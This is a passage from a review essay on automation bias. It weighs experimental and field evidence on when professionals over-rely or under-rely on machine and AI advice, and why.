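| Booth and colleagues | 108, in 72 encounters | Gave no advice | Plain robot | 16 of 21 lone people admitted the delivery robot, against 3 of 16 |
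| Lyell and colleagues | 120 medical students | In the cases with incorrect alerts | No software | Accepted 52–66% of false alarms |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | Correct suggestions | 20–46% right, against 80–82% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathologists | Some estimates | Own first estimate | 38 of 560 estimates changed from right to wrong |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 68 nurses and physicians | 11 of 21 | Correct recommendations | Accepted 50% of wrong ones, 84% of correct ones |

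The last two results for specialists, from Dratsch and Rosbach, can't be compared directly because the percentages have different denominators and count different errors. Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists were wrong in about 80% of the readings in which the suggestion was wrong, including cases where they would have been wrong anyway. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists were misled in 7% of estimates. They counted only changes from a right answer to a wrong one, and divided by all 560 estimates, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone.

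Suppose the AI was wrong in 140 of the 560 estimates, and the pathologists' first answer was right in 70 of those. The same 38 changes would then be 6.8% of all estimates, 27% of the wrong advice, and 54% of the cases in which wrong advice could turn a right answer into a wrong one. The last figure is 100% minus Schemmer and colleagues' relative self-reliance, and it most directly measures how often people give in to a wrong machine.

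The radiologists' results can also be converted to a share of all readings. Inexperienced radiologists were 59.9 points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, which happened in 30% of the 40 readings. That comes to 18% of all their readings, compared with 11% for the very experienced group. Both figures are still higher than the pathologists' 7%, but much closer to it than 80% is.

### How general is the effect?

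Reviewers have found automation bias in many fields, but they disagree about how much the evidence can show. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, pooled experiments on clinical decision support and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by a relative 26%. If clinicians working alone were wrong in 30% of cases, they would be wrong in about 38% with bad advice. This effect is much smaller than the best-known experiments suggest.

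A later review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan or interpreting an electrocardiogram. In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's study, by contrast, people with a single task caught nearly every failure. Lyell and Coiera suggest that bias depends on how hard it is to verify the machine's output. A person can see at a glance from a gauge that a monitor has missed a fault, but a doctor may have to work through the whole case again to check a suggested diagnosis.

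Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 newer studies with a total of 19,774 participants, from fields including healthcare and cognitive psychology. They included only experiments on automation bias or over-reliance. Researchers who study a bias tend to choose conditions in which they expect to find it, so the review is good evidence that the effect appears in many settings but weak evidence of how often it occurs.

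In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a more cautious review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) rates the evidence that reliance harms doctors' performance as a "signal", because it comes from single studies or from designs with important weaknesses. Sánchez concludes that these studies do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### Does expertise protect people?

Expertise seems to help people recognise wrong advice, but experts still follow some of it. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still misclassified more than half of those mammograms. The study had only 27 radiologists in three groups, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain. Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise similarly concluded that experience may reduce over-reliance but does not eliminate it.

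*Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer* (2020) suggests that experts are most vulnerable on hard cases. The study tested pathologists, including specialists in the field, with and without an AI model:

| Cases | Without the model | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Hardest | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

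The drop from 76% to 31% probably overstates the model's influence. The 76% is the pathologists' unassisted accuracy on all of the hardest cases, but the 31% covers only those that the model got wrong, some of which would have been unusually difficult for people too. A fair comparison would use the pathologists' unassisted accuracy on those same slides.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This may be compatible with the result for radiologists, because a radiologist who receives a wrong suggestion can use expertise to judge it. A pilot whose warning system stays silent must first decide to look, and has little reason to after years of flights on which silence meant that all was well.

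Knowing about AI does not seem to be enough to stop people from over-relying on it either. Sánchez reports a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice.

### From planted errors to real ones

The machines in most of these experiments were wrong far more often than an organisation would normally tolerate. Suggestions were wrong 30% of the time in Dratsch and colleagues' main test and in 52% of Choudhury and colleagues' cases. Researchers plant this many errors to have enough to measure, but the high error rate exaggerates the total harm a machine would do in practice.

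In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, correct support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. At those rates, the software would prevent more errors than it causes as long as it is wrong in fewer than about 40% of cases. If it were wrong in 5% of cases, errors would fall by about half (0.95 × 58.8% − 0.05 × 86.6% = 51.5%). These estimates assume that the cases are equally difficult and that students would respond to each alert as they did in the experiment.

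The second assumption is doubtful, because people who see a machine make an error every few minutes have reason to stay alert. When errors are rare, people may check less and so follow a larger share of them. Laboratory studies can therefore overestimate how many mistakes people make with a machine while underestimating how likely they are to follow any one of its errors.

Frequent errors also make scepticism look better than it is. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, participants were about three times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one. At the same rejection rates, people using a system that was right 95% of the time would reject 25 wrong recommendations and about 156 correct ones out of every 1,000. They would probably become less suspicious of such a system, but would then also accept more of its errors.

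Evidence from real practice is scarcer and more mixed. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to breast screening either with AI support or with the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. If they had been overlooking cancers that the AI missed, more women should have been diagnosed between screenings, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The trial did not measure how often radiologists followed a wrong output, but it does show that a good system can improve results overall even if accuracy falls steeply on planted errors, as it did in the study by Dratsch and colleagues.

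Other systems have done clear harm. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, a lower rate than in most of the laboratory experiments. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

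In the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system mistook a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 for threats, and three aircrew died. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had acted on the system's classification even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. Accidents like these show that people follow faulty machines when lives are at stake, but we can't use them to work out how often, because nobody investigates the times an operator doubted the machine and held fire.

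## Why do people stop checking?

Someone who follows a faulty machine may never have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked and followed the machine anyway. Researchers have four main explanations for this. More than one can apply to the same person, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What happens | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Other tasks draw attention away from a machine that rarely fails | People with only one task will catch its failures |
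| Effort | The machine's output takes the place of a search for evidence | People will follow it less when contrary evidence is in plain view |
| Authority | People give the machine's judgement more weight than their own | People will follow it even after seeing contrary evidence |
| Shared responsibility | People treat the machine as a colleague who has already checked | People will check less carefully even when they have time to spare |

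### How attention drifts away

Parasuraman and Manzey developed the most detailed attention account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that explains complacency and automation bias with a single model. It has four steps:

1. Some conditions incline an operator to check less. They include a machine that has been reliable, other tasks that need doing at the same time, and a personal readiness to trust machines.
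2. The operator pays less attention to the machine's work, either by looking at the underlying data less often or by looking without taking it in.
3. The operator's idea of what is happening goes out of date.
4. If the machine is right, this does no harm. If it is wrong, the operator misses the problem (an omission error) or acts on bad advice (a commission error).

When an operator skips a check and no harm follows, they become a little more willing to skip the next one. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. Operators trust the machine less and check it more after they notice a failure.

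Operators of a reliable machine learn to check less because their checks rarely find an error. Suppose a payment screener is wrong in 1% of cases, and a clerk checks half the payments and catches 60% of the errors among them. The clerk will catch an error about once in every 333 payments. If the clerk gradually cuts back to checking one payment in ten, that falls to about once in 1,667. Checking less therefore gives the clerk less evidence that checking is needed, unless the errors come to light in some other way, such as through customers' complaints.

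Experiments partly support both halves of the loop. In *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024), people playing rock-paper-scissors with advice from an algorithm relied on it more after early successes and less after early errors. But noticing a failure does not always make people more careful. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments by Riley in which students were just as likely to use an automated aid after it had failed as before, and a third of pilots kept using it the whole time it was failing.

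Incident reports suggest that people also stop checking when other tasks distract them. Gawron summarises an analysis of 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the main problem and distraction by another task was the most common reason for it. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason. The reports came from aviation staff, who may find it easier to admit to being busy than to being complacent. But some accidents clearly involved distraction. In 1972 the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were preoccupied with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude, and the aircraft flew into the Everglades.

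The evidence on personal readiness to trust machines is harder to interpret. Gawron describes a study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students monitored an automated system while steering and managing fuel by hand. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about their potential for complacency were worse at monitoring the system. They were also worse at steering, which would be surprising if they had simply shifted their attention from the system to their own tasks. Questionnaire scores also correlated with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses such as missing road signs (0.71), so the questionnaire may partly measure how easily people's minds wander.

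The model's main weakness is that it can fit almost any result, because it allows characteristics of the person, the situation and the machine to interact. It is more useful as a list of possible causes than as a theory that an experiment could refute.

### Bias without distraction

Lyell and Coiera found in their review that people with a single task sometimes miss a machine's failures, so competing tasks do not fully explain why people stop checking.

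Effort explains the single-task results better. On this account, people use a machine's output as what Mosier and colleagues call a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The account rests on the cognitive miser hypothesis, which holds that people tend to make decisions with as little mental work as possible. It would explain why bias might depend on how hard the output is to check, as Lyell and Coiera suggest. It also fits Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment, in which students accepted false alarms partly because they looked up less of the drug information that could have shown them the alarms were false.

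Jovchevski and colleagues summarise two results from Skitka and colleagues which suggest that whether effort or authority matters more depends on how easy the information is to obtain. In an early study where all the relevant data were easy to see, belief in the superior judgement of computers strongly predicted whether people followed a recommendation that the data contradicted. In later work, the link between this belief and such commission errors was fairly weak. Skitka and colleagues concluded that vigilance and effort matter much more than beliefs about the computer once information is harder to obtain.

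Shared responsibility is harder to separate from effort, because someone who thinks a colleague has checked has less reason to work hard. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, tested the effect of sharing responsibility by having people search circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. Of the five defects the robot missed, people working after it found an average of 3.3, while people working alone found 4.2.

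Both groups looked over almost the whole surface of each board, took their time and rated their own effort as high. If the people working with the robot had knowingly left the job to it, they would probably have searched less or finished sooner. Instead, they seem to have carried out a full inspection with less concentration. A supervisor who recorded only how long they looked would not have noticed the difference.

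### Looking at the evidence and following the machine

People can look at the right display without acting on it. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots during an hour in a simulator. The pilots often failed to notice that the automation had switched to a different way of flying the aircraft. In some cases they had looked at the display that showed the change but had not worked out what it meant for the aircraft.

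An eye-tracker records where pilots look, but it can't show why one looks at a warning and carries on. The pilot may not have taken the warning in, or may have understood it and decided that the automation was more likely to be right. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguished three ways people came to follow a wrong recommendation in a simulated control task. Some had not checked all the relevant readings, some had checked them but apparently not taken them in, and others had discounted the readings that contradicted the aid. Only the last group clearly fits the authority account. Parasuraman and Manzey had warned in 2010 that there was little evidence on whether people who make such errors give the machine's output too much weight or neglect what they have seen.

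### Does calling advice "AI" make people follow it?

An experiment can test the authority account more directly by having people form their own judgement before they receive advice. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck did this in *Trust and reliance on AI* (2024) with a game played for money, whose design they explain in their earlier paper, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023). In each round, a player gets a new partner and either keeps a sum of money or hands it over. If the player hands it over, the money is tripled, and the partner then returns half of it or keeps everything.

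In the fourth of six rounds, players saw how their new partner had behaved before and judged what the partner would do. Some then received advice labelled as coming from an AI or an expert, while a control group received none. Among players who thought their partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group handed over the money, compared with 44% of those who received AI-labelled advice to cooperate. Expert-labelled advice had no significant effect.

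Following the AI's advice here is hard to justify. Under the rules in the earlier paper, a player who hands over $1 gets back either $1.50 or nothing, so handing it over pays only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to return the money. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 10% chance. For the AI's recommendation to raise that to two-thirds, the AI would have to be 18 times as likely to recommend cooperating with a partner who would return the money as with one who would not. The players had no evidence that it was nearly that reliable. They received its advice only once, and the advice was based on the partner's past choices, which they had already seen.

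The experiment is good evidence for the authority account because the players had no other task to distract them and had already examined the evidence. Shared responsibility is a less likely explanation, since players could have blamed an expert for a bad decision as easily as an AI. But the 6% and 44% figures come from a subgroup of the players, and a non-significant result for the expert does not prove that people treated the two labels differently. In a later, simplified version of the game, there was no significant difference between advice from ChatGPT and advice from another participant.

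### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into weak and strong types. Weak bias, which is close to complacency, is following a machine's output, or its silence, without checking accessible evidence that contradicts it. Strong bias is following the machine even after attending to such evidence. The Royal Majesty's second officer showed weak bias when he trusted the GPS position without checking it, and strong bias when he disregarded the lookouts.

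In this scheme, evidence counts as accessible only if a person with the right expertise could recognise that it contradicts the machine. A person who misses evidence is not biased if bad design or an excessive workload made it unreasonably hard to find. Jovchevski and colleagues see weak bias as negligence, a failure to take the care the job requires, and strong bias as a form of deference, in which people treat the machine's judgement as more credible than their own simply because it comes from the machine.

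Their main example of strong bias is Rosbach and colleagues' experiment with pathologists, who made their own assessments before adopting the AI system's. Taking the AI's advice changed 38 assessments from right to wrong and improved accuracy in 29 others. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

### Is it rational to defer when unsure?

A reviewer of Jovchevski and colleagues' paper objected that the pathologists may have been unsure of their own estimates. Someone who doubts their own answer and has had good experience with a system may be right to accept its answer, even if that answer turns out to be wrong. Rosbach and colleagues did not control for confidence, so nobody can tell how many of the 38 harmful changes were made for this reason. Strong bias would then be clear only when people felt sure the machine was wrong and followed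 it anyway, and the reviewer doubted that such cases exist.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply first that confidence is irrelevant to the definition of overtrust. Trust is well calibrated if it matches the system's abilities, which a person's self-doubt does not change. This is true of trust but does not settle whether relying on the system is a mistake. If the system is right more often than a pathologist in the cases the pathologist feels unsure about, deferring is sensible, and the pathologist can use low confidence as a signal to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues also identify overtrust by whether the final decision was correct, the outcome-based standard that Fok and Weld criticise.

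In their second reply, Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who thinks a small-business applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't confident about it. An AI system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's training data contained too few people with gig-economy incomes, but defers to the system because it has usually been accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased, however unsure the officer was.

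This reply works better because the officer had a specific reason to doubt the system in this case and ignored it. But the outcome should not matter, since the officer's reasoning was equally poor either way. The example also covers fewer cases than Jovchevski and colleagues need, since a pathologist who knows of no such flaw in the system may have good reason to defer.

The experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues is the best evidence offered by those who argue that strong bias exists. Players who rated cooperation very unlikely had a firm view, and they knew nothing about the AI's record that could justify changing it. If the result holds up, strong bias exists, but the experiment does not show how much of the pathologists' behaviour was due to bias.

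Researchers could ask people how confident they are before showing them the advice, then measure how often the people and the system are right at each level of confidence. Studies disagree about how much self-confidence affects reliance. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites work suggesting that self-confidence may influence reliance more than confidence in the AI does, while Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs about the AI's accuracy mattered much more than self-confidence.

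### Why more automation can make rare failures worse

All four explanations suggest that people will be least prepared for a failure when the machine does most of the work. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. More automation improves results while the system works, but makes people perform worse when it fails.

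Onnasch and colleagues tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree if it took over more of a task or a later stage of it, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. The rank correlations were positive if people did better with more automation. They averaged 0.51 for routine performance, −0.34 for performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over, and −0.29 for people's awareness of the situation.

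The trade-off seemed to be steepest when the machine began choosing actions as well as analysing information. In the six studies that covered this change, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. One explanation is that people who choose the actions themselves have to keep track of what is going on, so they are better prepared to take over. This fits the attention account, but the evidence for the −0.90 figure is limited, because only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and both were by researchers who also worked on the meta-analysis.

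More automation can be the better choice even when the trade-off is steep. Suppose a more automated version of a system saves $2 each time it works but adds $500 to the cost of each failure. It is the better choice if it fails in fewer than about one case in 250. An organisation might then reasonably accept that its staff will handle the failures badly.

The meta-analysis has also drawn criticism for its choice of studies. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), point out that only four of the 18 studies used participants who were not students, and they found almost no sign of the trade-off in those four. Commercial pilots did better with more automation in routine flight, but that study gave no figure for performance during failures. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any measure, and in one study of military personnel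 more automation made routine performance worse.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning reported an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews were more aware of the situation when they had more automation, and they handled failures no worse.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation. The automation was a computerised aid that guided crews through procedures, and it kept working when a valve in the plant failed, so there was no reason to expect a more automated aid to hurt performance. Awareness was measured by asking which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. The experiment did not measure routine performance,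 and it may have had too few crews to detect a difference in how they handled failures. The operators' own ratings, however, did suggest that more automation left them less in control.

The objection about the valve is the most serious, because we learn little about what happens when a helpful aid stops working by studying one that keeps working. But the objection only removes evidence against the lumberjack effect, without adding any for it. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the effect's application to real workplaces an open question. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that the dispute depends partly on what counts as a failure of automation, and that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad. The Royal Majesty is a difficult case, because its GPS receiver worked as designed after losing the signal, yet the officers were just as poorly prepared as if the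 receiver had broken.

The effect is even less certain for generative AI. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) notes that these systems automate all four stages of a task at once for untrained users, whereas earlier studies involved trained operators doing well-defined tasks. Many of those operators were students with a few hours of practice, so the evidence for professionals is also limited.

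### When overriding the machine is risky

Some people follow a machine without trusting it, because their employer or profession makes it safer to agree. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Many did not think it particularly reliable, but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues also describe NarxCare, a system that American doctors consult before prescribing opioids. Doctors who go against its recommendations risk being flagged as overprescribers, which can damage their reputation and even lead to the loss of their licence.

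Such incentives can make people follow output that they believe is wrong. Suppose an employer blames a clerk ten times as much for wrongly overriding a payment screener as for wrongly following it. A clerk who wants to avoid blame will override the screener only when at least 91% sure that it is wrong (10 ÷ 11). A clerk who is 80% sure will therefore follow the screener, despite correctly judging that it is probably wrong.

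An organisation can also leave people no time to check. During the war in Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to list potential targets, and analysts reportedly approved some of them within seconds. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, automation bias is the wrong explanation for the resulting deaths. They call this wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system.

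An investigator can separate the two kinds of cause by asking people privately what they would have decided if nobody could blame them. If they privately disagree with the machine but their recorded decisions match its output, the pressure comes from the institution. If they privately agree with output that is wrong, a more likely cause is attention, effort or authority. The causes can become harder to separate over time, because people who are penalised for disagreeing may eventually stop forming their own judgement.

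## When do people trust machines too little?

People also turn down machines that would have helped them. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm, even one that does better than a person. *Algorithm appreciation* is a preference for an algorithm's advice over a person's. Experiments have found both, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to over-rely on machines.

### Dropping an algorithm after it errs

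In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast real outcomes and then choose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their pay. In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well MBA students had done. Before choosing between the model and themselves, some saw the model's forecasts for 15 students, some made their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone who saw or made forecasts also learned the students' actual results.

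The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every study. In the first, they correlated with the results at 0.53, compared with 0.16 for people's. Yet people who had seen both sets of forecasts were less likely to bet on the model than people who had never seen it perform. As a correlation, this effect was 0.38 in the first study and between 0.12 and 0.23 in the three others that tested it. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both had just watched the model forecast better than the person. People consistently lost confidence in the model after seeing its errors, but mostly did not lose confidence in a person after seeing that person's larger errors.

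The model's advantage in the first study was easy to overlook, since it was off by 23 percentile points on average and people were off by 27. In two later studies on airline passenger numbers, the model's errors were half as large as people's, and the effect was weaker (0.12 and 0.15).

Some businesses also seem to neglect useful algorithms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) cites a survey of 240 firms. Many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors, though they may also have been better run in other ways.

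### Preferring an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice but labelled it as coming from either an algorithm or other people. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164) and guessed again. They moved 45% of the way towards the estimate if they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The label had a similar effect on forecasts of songs' chart positions (37% against 21%) and of how attractive one person would find another (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the last of these results, and on average the researchers expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

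The two sets of findings are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm err. When Logg and colleagues reused Dietvorst and colleagues' airline task in another experiment, without showing any record of past performance, 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant and 66% chose it over themselves. The difference suggests that some apparent distrust of machines comes from people's confidence in themselves.

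People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. Logg and colleagues told some people that their advice came from an algorithm drawing on 314 earlier participants, and others that it came from one participant picked at random. To be as accurate as possible, people should have adopted the algorithm's estimate outright and moved halfway towards the single participant's. They moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 24% of the way towards the participant's, so they fell short by 66 percentage points with the algorithm and 26 with the participant.

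### False alarms and ignored warnings

Someone who ignores a warning may simply have worked out that it is probably false. The chance that an alarm is real is

**P(real | alarm) = b·h ÷ (b·h + (1 − b)·f)**

where

- b is the share of cases in which the event occurs
- h is the share of events that set off the alarm
- f is the share of normal cases that set it off.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 breaks sanctions law, and a screener flags 95% of unlawful payments and 2% of lawful ones. A flagged payment then has only a 4.5% chance of being unlawful, so about 21 alerts in 22 are false. Flagging every unlawful payment would raise that chance only to 4.8%, but flagging 0.2% of lawful payments instead of 2% would raise it to 32%.

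Whether a clerk should ignore such alerts depends on the stakes. If an investigation costs $50 and stopping an unlawful payment saves $1,000, the average investigation saves $45, which is less than it costs. If stopping the payment saves $100,000, the average investigation saves about $4,500, so the clerk should investigate every alert even though nearly all are false.

Meyer's distinction implies that false alarms should make people respond less to alerts, while misses should make them rely less on the system's silence. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that these effects are not fully separate. Students did a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system. An aid that missed faults seemed to affect only how much they relied on its silence, but an aid prone to false alarms affected both behaviours and hurt overall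 performance more.

Professionals who have other evidence may be able to ignore only the false alarms. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Rice and colleagues examined 495 warnings of possible mid-air conflicts, nearly half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they were ignoring the true ones. They could see the aircraft on their own displays and often acted before the alert sounded.

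### Doctors who keep their first diagnosis

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists each judged 24 sets of skin-lesion images, first alone and then with advice from an AI system with a stated accuracy of 80%. When the dermatologists were wrong at first and the advice was right, they corrected their answer only 10% of the time. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%, although always following its advice would have given them 79%.

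The scoring probably exaggerates the dermatologists' resistance to correct advice. They answered on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (malignant), and Küper and colleagues counted any answer from 41 to 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion after correct advice therefore counted as not having taken it.

The same data can also suggest either error, depending on which cases one counts:

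| Cases counted | Wrong despite correct advice | Wrong after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,251 of 4,237 (30%) | 625 of 1,115 (56%) |
| Only those where either the dermatologist or the AI was right at first, but not both | 1,245 of 1,384 (90%) | 82 of 569 (14%) |

Errors of under-reliance outnumber errors of over-reliance in both rows, partly because the AI was right about four times as often as it was wrong, so people had more correct advice to reject. When the errors are measured as rates, over-reliance looks worse in the first row and under-reliance looks worse in the second. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) recommends leaving out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. By that measure, the dermatologists under-relied, because the AI was right in 71% of the disagreements in the second row and they switched to its answer in 11%.

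In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. Yet even the participants who overrode it most often followed more than half of its wrong advice.

Two reviews that found more under-reliance than over-reliance also count cases where the person and the machine disagreed. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the advice contradicted them, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was correct and rejected it 80% of the time if it was wrong. They missed a correction in about 14% of all cases and were misled in about 3%.

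In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini pooled six of their own simulations, involving more than 300 medical professionals. When the AI disagreed with them, the professionals kept their first diagnosis 72% of the time. The researchers found reliance appropriate in only 28% of cases, but this is less alarming than it sounds. When a doctor was right and the AI agreed, they counted the case as appropriate only if the doctor's confidence rose, which is impossible for a doctor who was already certain. The pattern reversed in the smallest study, where seven orthopaedic specialists took correct advice more often than they refused it.

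Cabitza and colleagues always had people answer before seeing the advice, as Küper and colleagues did, and people may defend an answer they have already given. They do this with human advisers too. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice. By contrast, participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study, who were mostly nurses, saw the recommendation along with the case. They accepted most of the correct advice and half of the wrong advice.

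Whether people answer before or after seeing the advice may not explain all of this contrast. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people agreed with correct advice more often when they saw it alongside the faces than when they decided first. But that comparison left out cases where the first decision already matched the AI's. When the researchers included those cases, people who decided first agreed more often.

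The same people can trust a machine too little in some situations and too much in others. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. When players saw an AI's suggestion after answering, they failed to adopt a correct suggestion (3.9%) more often than they gave up a right answer for a wrong one (1.7%). But players could also let an AI answer on its own or silence it, and 73% of their decisions to silence an AI came later than was best.

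Wrong advice can still do harm when average reliance is low. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies.

### Which explanations hold up?

There is good experimental evidence that seeing errors causes aversion, because Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the model's record or not. But this cannot explain the dermatologists' resistance, since they did not learn which advice was wrong until they had finished. Logg and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people still preferred a computer's arguments after seeing it err. People favour their own judgement over an algorithm's more than they favour another person's judgement over an algorithm's. This finding also comes from random assignment, and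 it fits the dermatologists' resistance better.

Trust also depends on how competent people are told a machine is. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments that others had taken as proof that patients always prefer a human. Patients preferred the human when the two had equal records, but clearly preferred the AI when they knew it was better. Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, describe Hou and Jung's similar proposal that people accept advice from machines presented as highly competent and reject advice from machines presented as less competent than humans. The dermatologists knew the system's stated accuracy but not their own, so they may have thought they were more accurate.

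The evidence on personal or moral tasks is mixed. Logg and colleagues found that people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to a person's even when predicting romantic attraction, but they cite other studies in which people preferred friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes. Friends know their taste, so the advice in those studies may not have been equally good. Aydin and Malle had either an AI or a human legal adviser give people arguments about parole and an insanity plea. Both advisers changed people's opinions about as much, but people trusted the AI less, especially its morals. People can therefore report less trust in an AI and still be influenced by it as much as by a person. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* points the other way. It found that people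 preferred human advice when they had to act on it, but not when they judged it as bystanders.

Experts seem to take less advice, though researchers cannot assign expertise at random. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 laypeople. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the laypeople's. In Küper and colleagues' study, more experienced dermatologists also relied less on the AI.

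The difficulty of checking a machine's advice is the least supported explanation for under-reliance. None of these experiments varied how hard the same advice was to check, so they do not test Lyell and Coiera's suggestion that this difficulty affects how much people rely on a machine.

### Does the law worry about the wrong error?

Woods argues in *Robophobia* that legal scholars worry about how machines judge people but rarely about how people judge machines. He thinks lawmakers should ask whether a machine does better than the existing method, not whether it has flaws. Woods accepts that people sometimes over-rely on machines, but thinks that a bias against them is widespread and harmful.

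Woods gives the example of Arizona, whose governor stopped Uber's self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people there in 2018 and drew no comparable response. But human drivers covered far more miles, so the totals do not show which was safer. Woods also cites studies in which patients chose a human provider even when told that a machine was more effective, but Pezzo and Beckstead's reanalysis conflicts with this finding. Even with these objections, a regulator who demands perfection from a machine may keep a worse human process in place.

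One argument for paying more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance is that they cause different harms. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument about community health workers. If a worker rejects a chatbot's correct answer, the patient still gets the usual care, because the worker falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues. But a worker who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose.

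The argument that over-reliance does more harm than under-reliance is persuasive where the usual care is good, but less so where it is poor or a missed diagnosis could be fatal. The total harm also depends on how often each error occurs. In Berger and colleagues' data, people missed a correction about five times as often as wrong advice misled them. At those rates, over-reliance does more total harm only if each instance is, on average, more than about five times as damaging as a missed correction.

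## Do chatbots and AI agents change the pattern?

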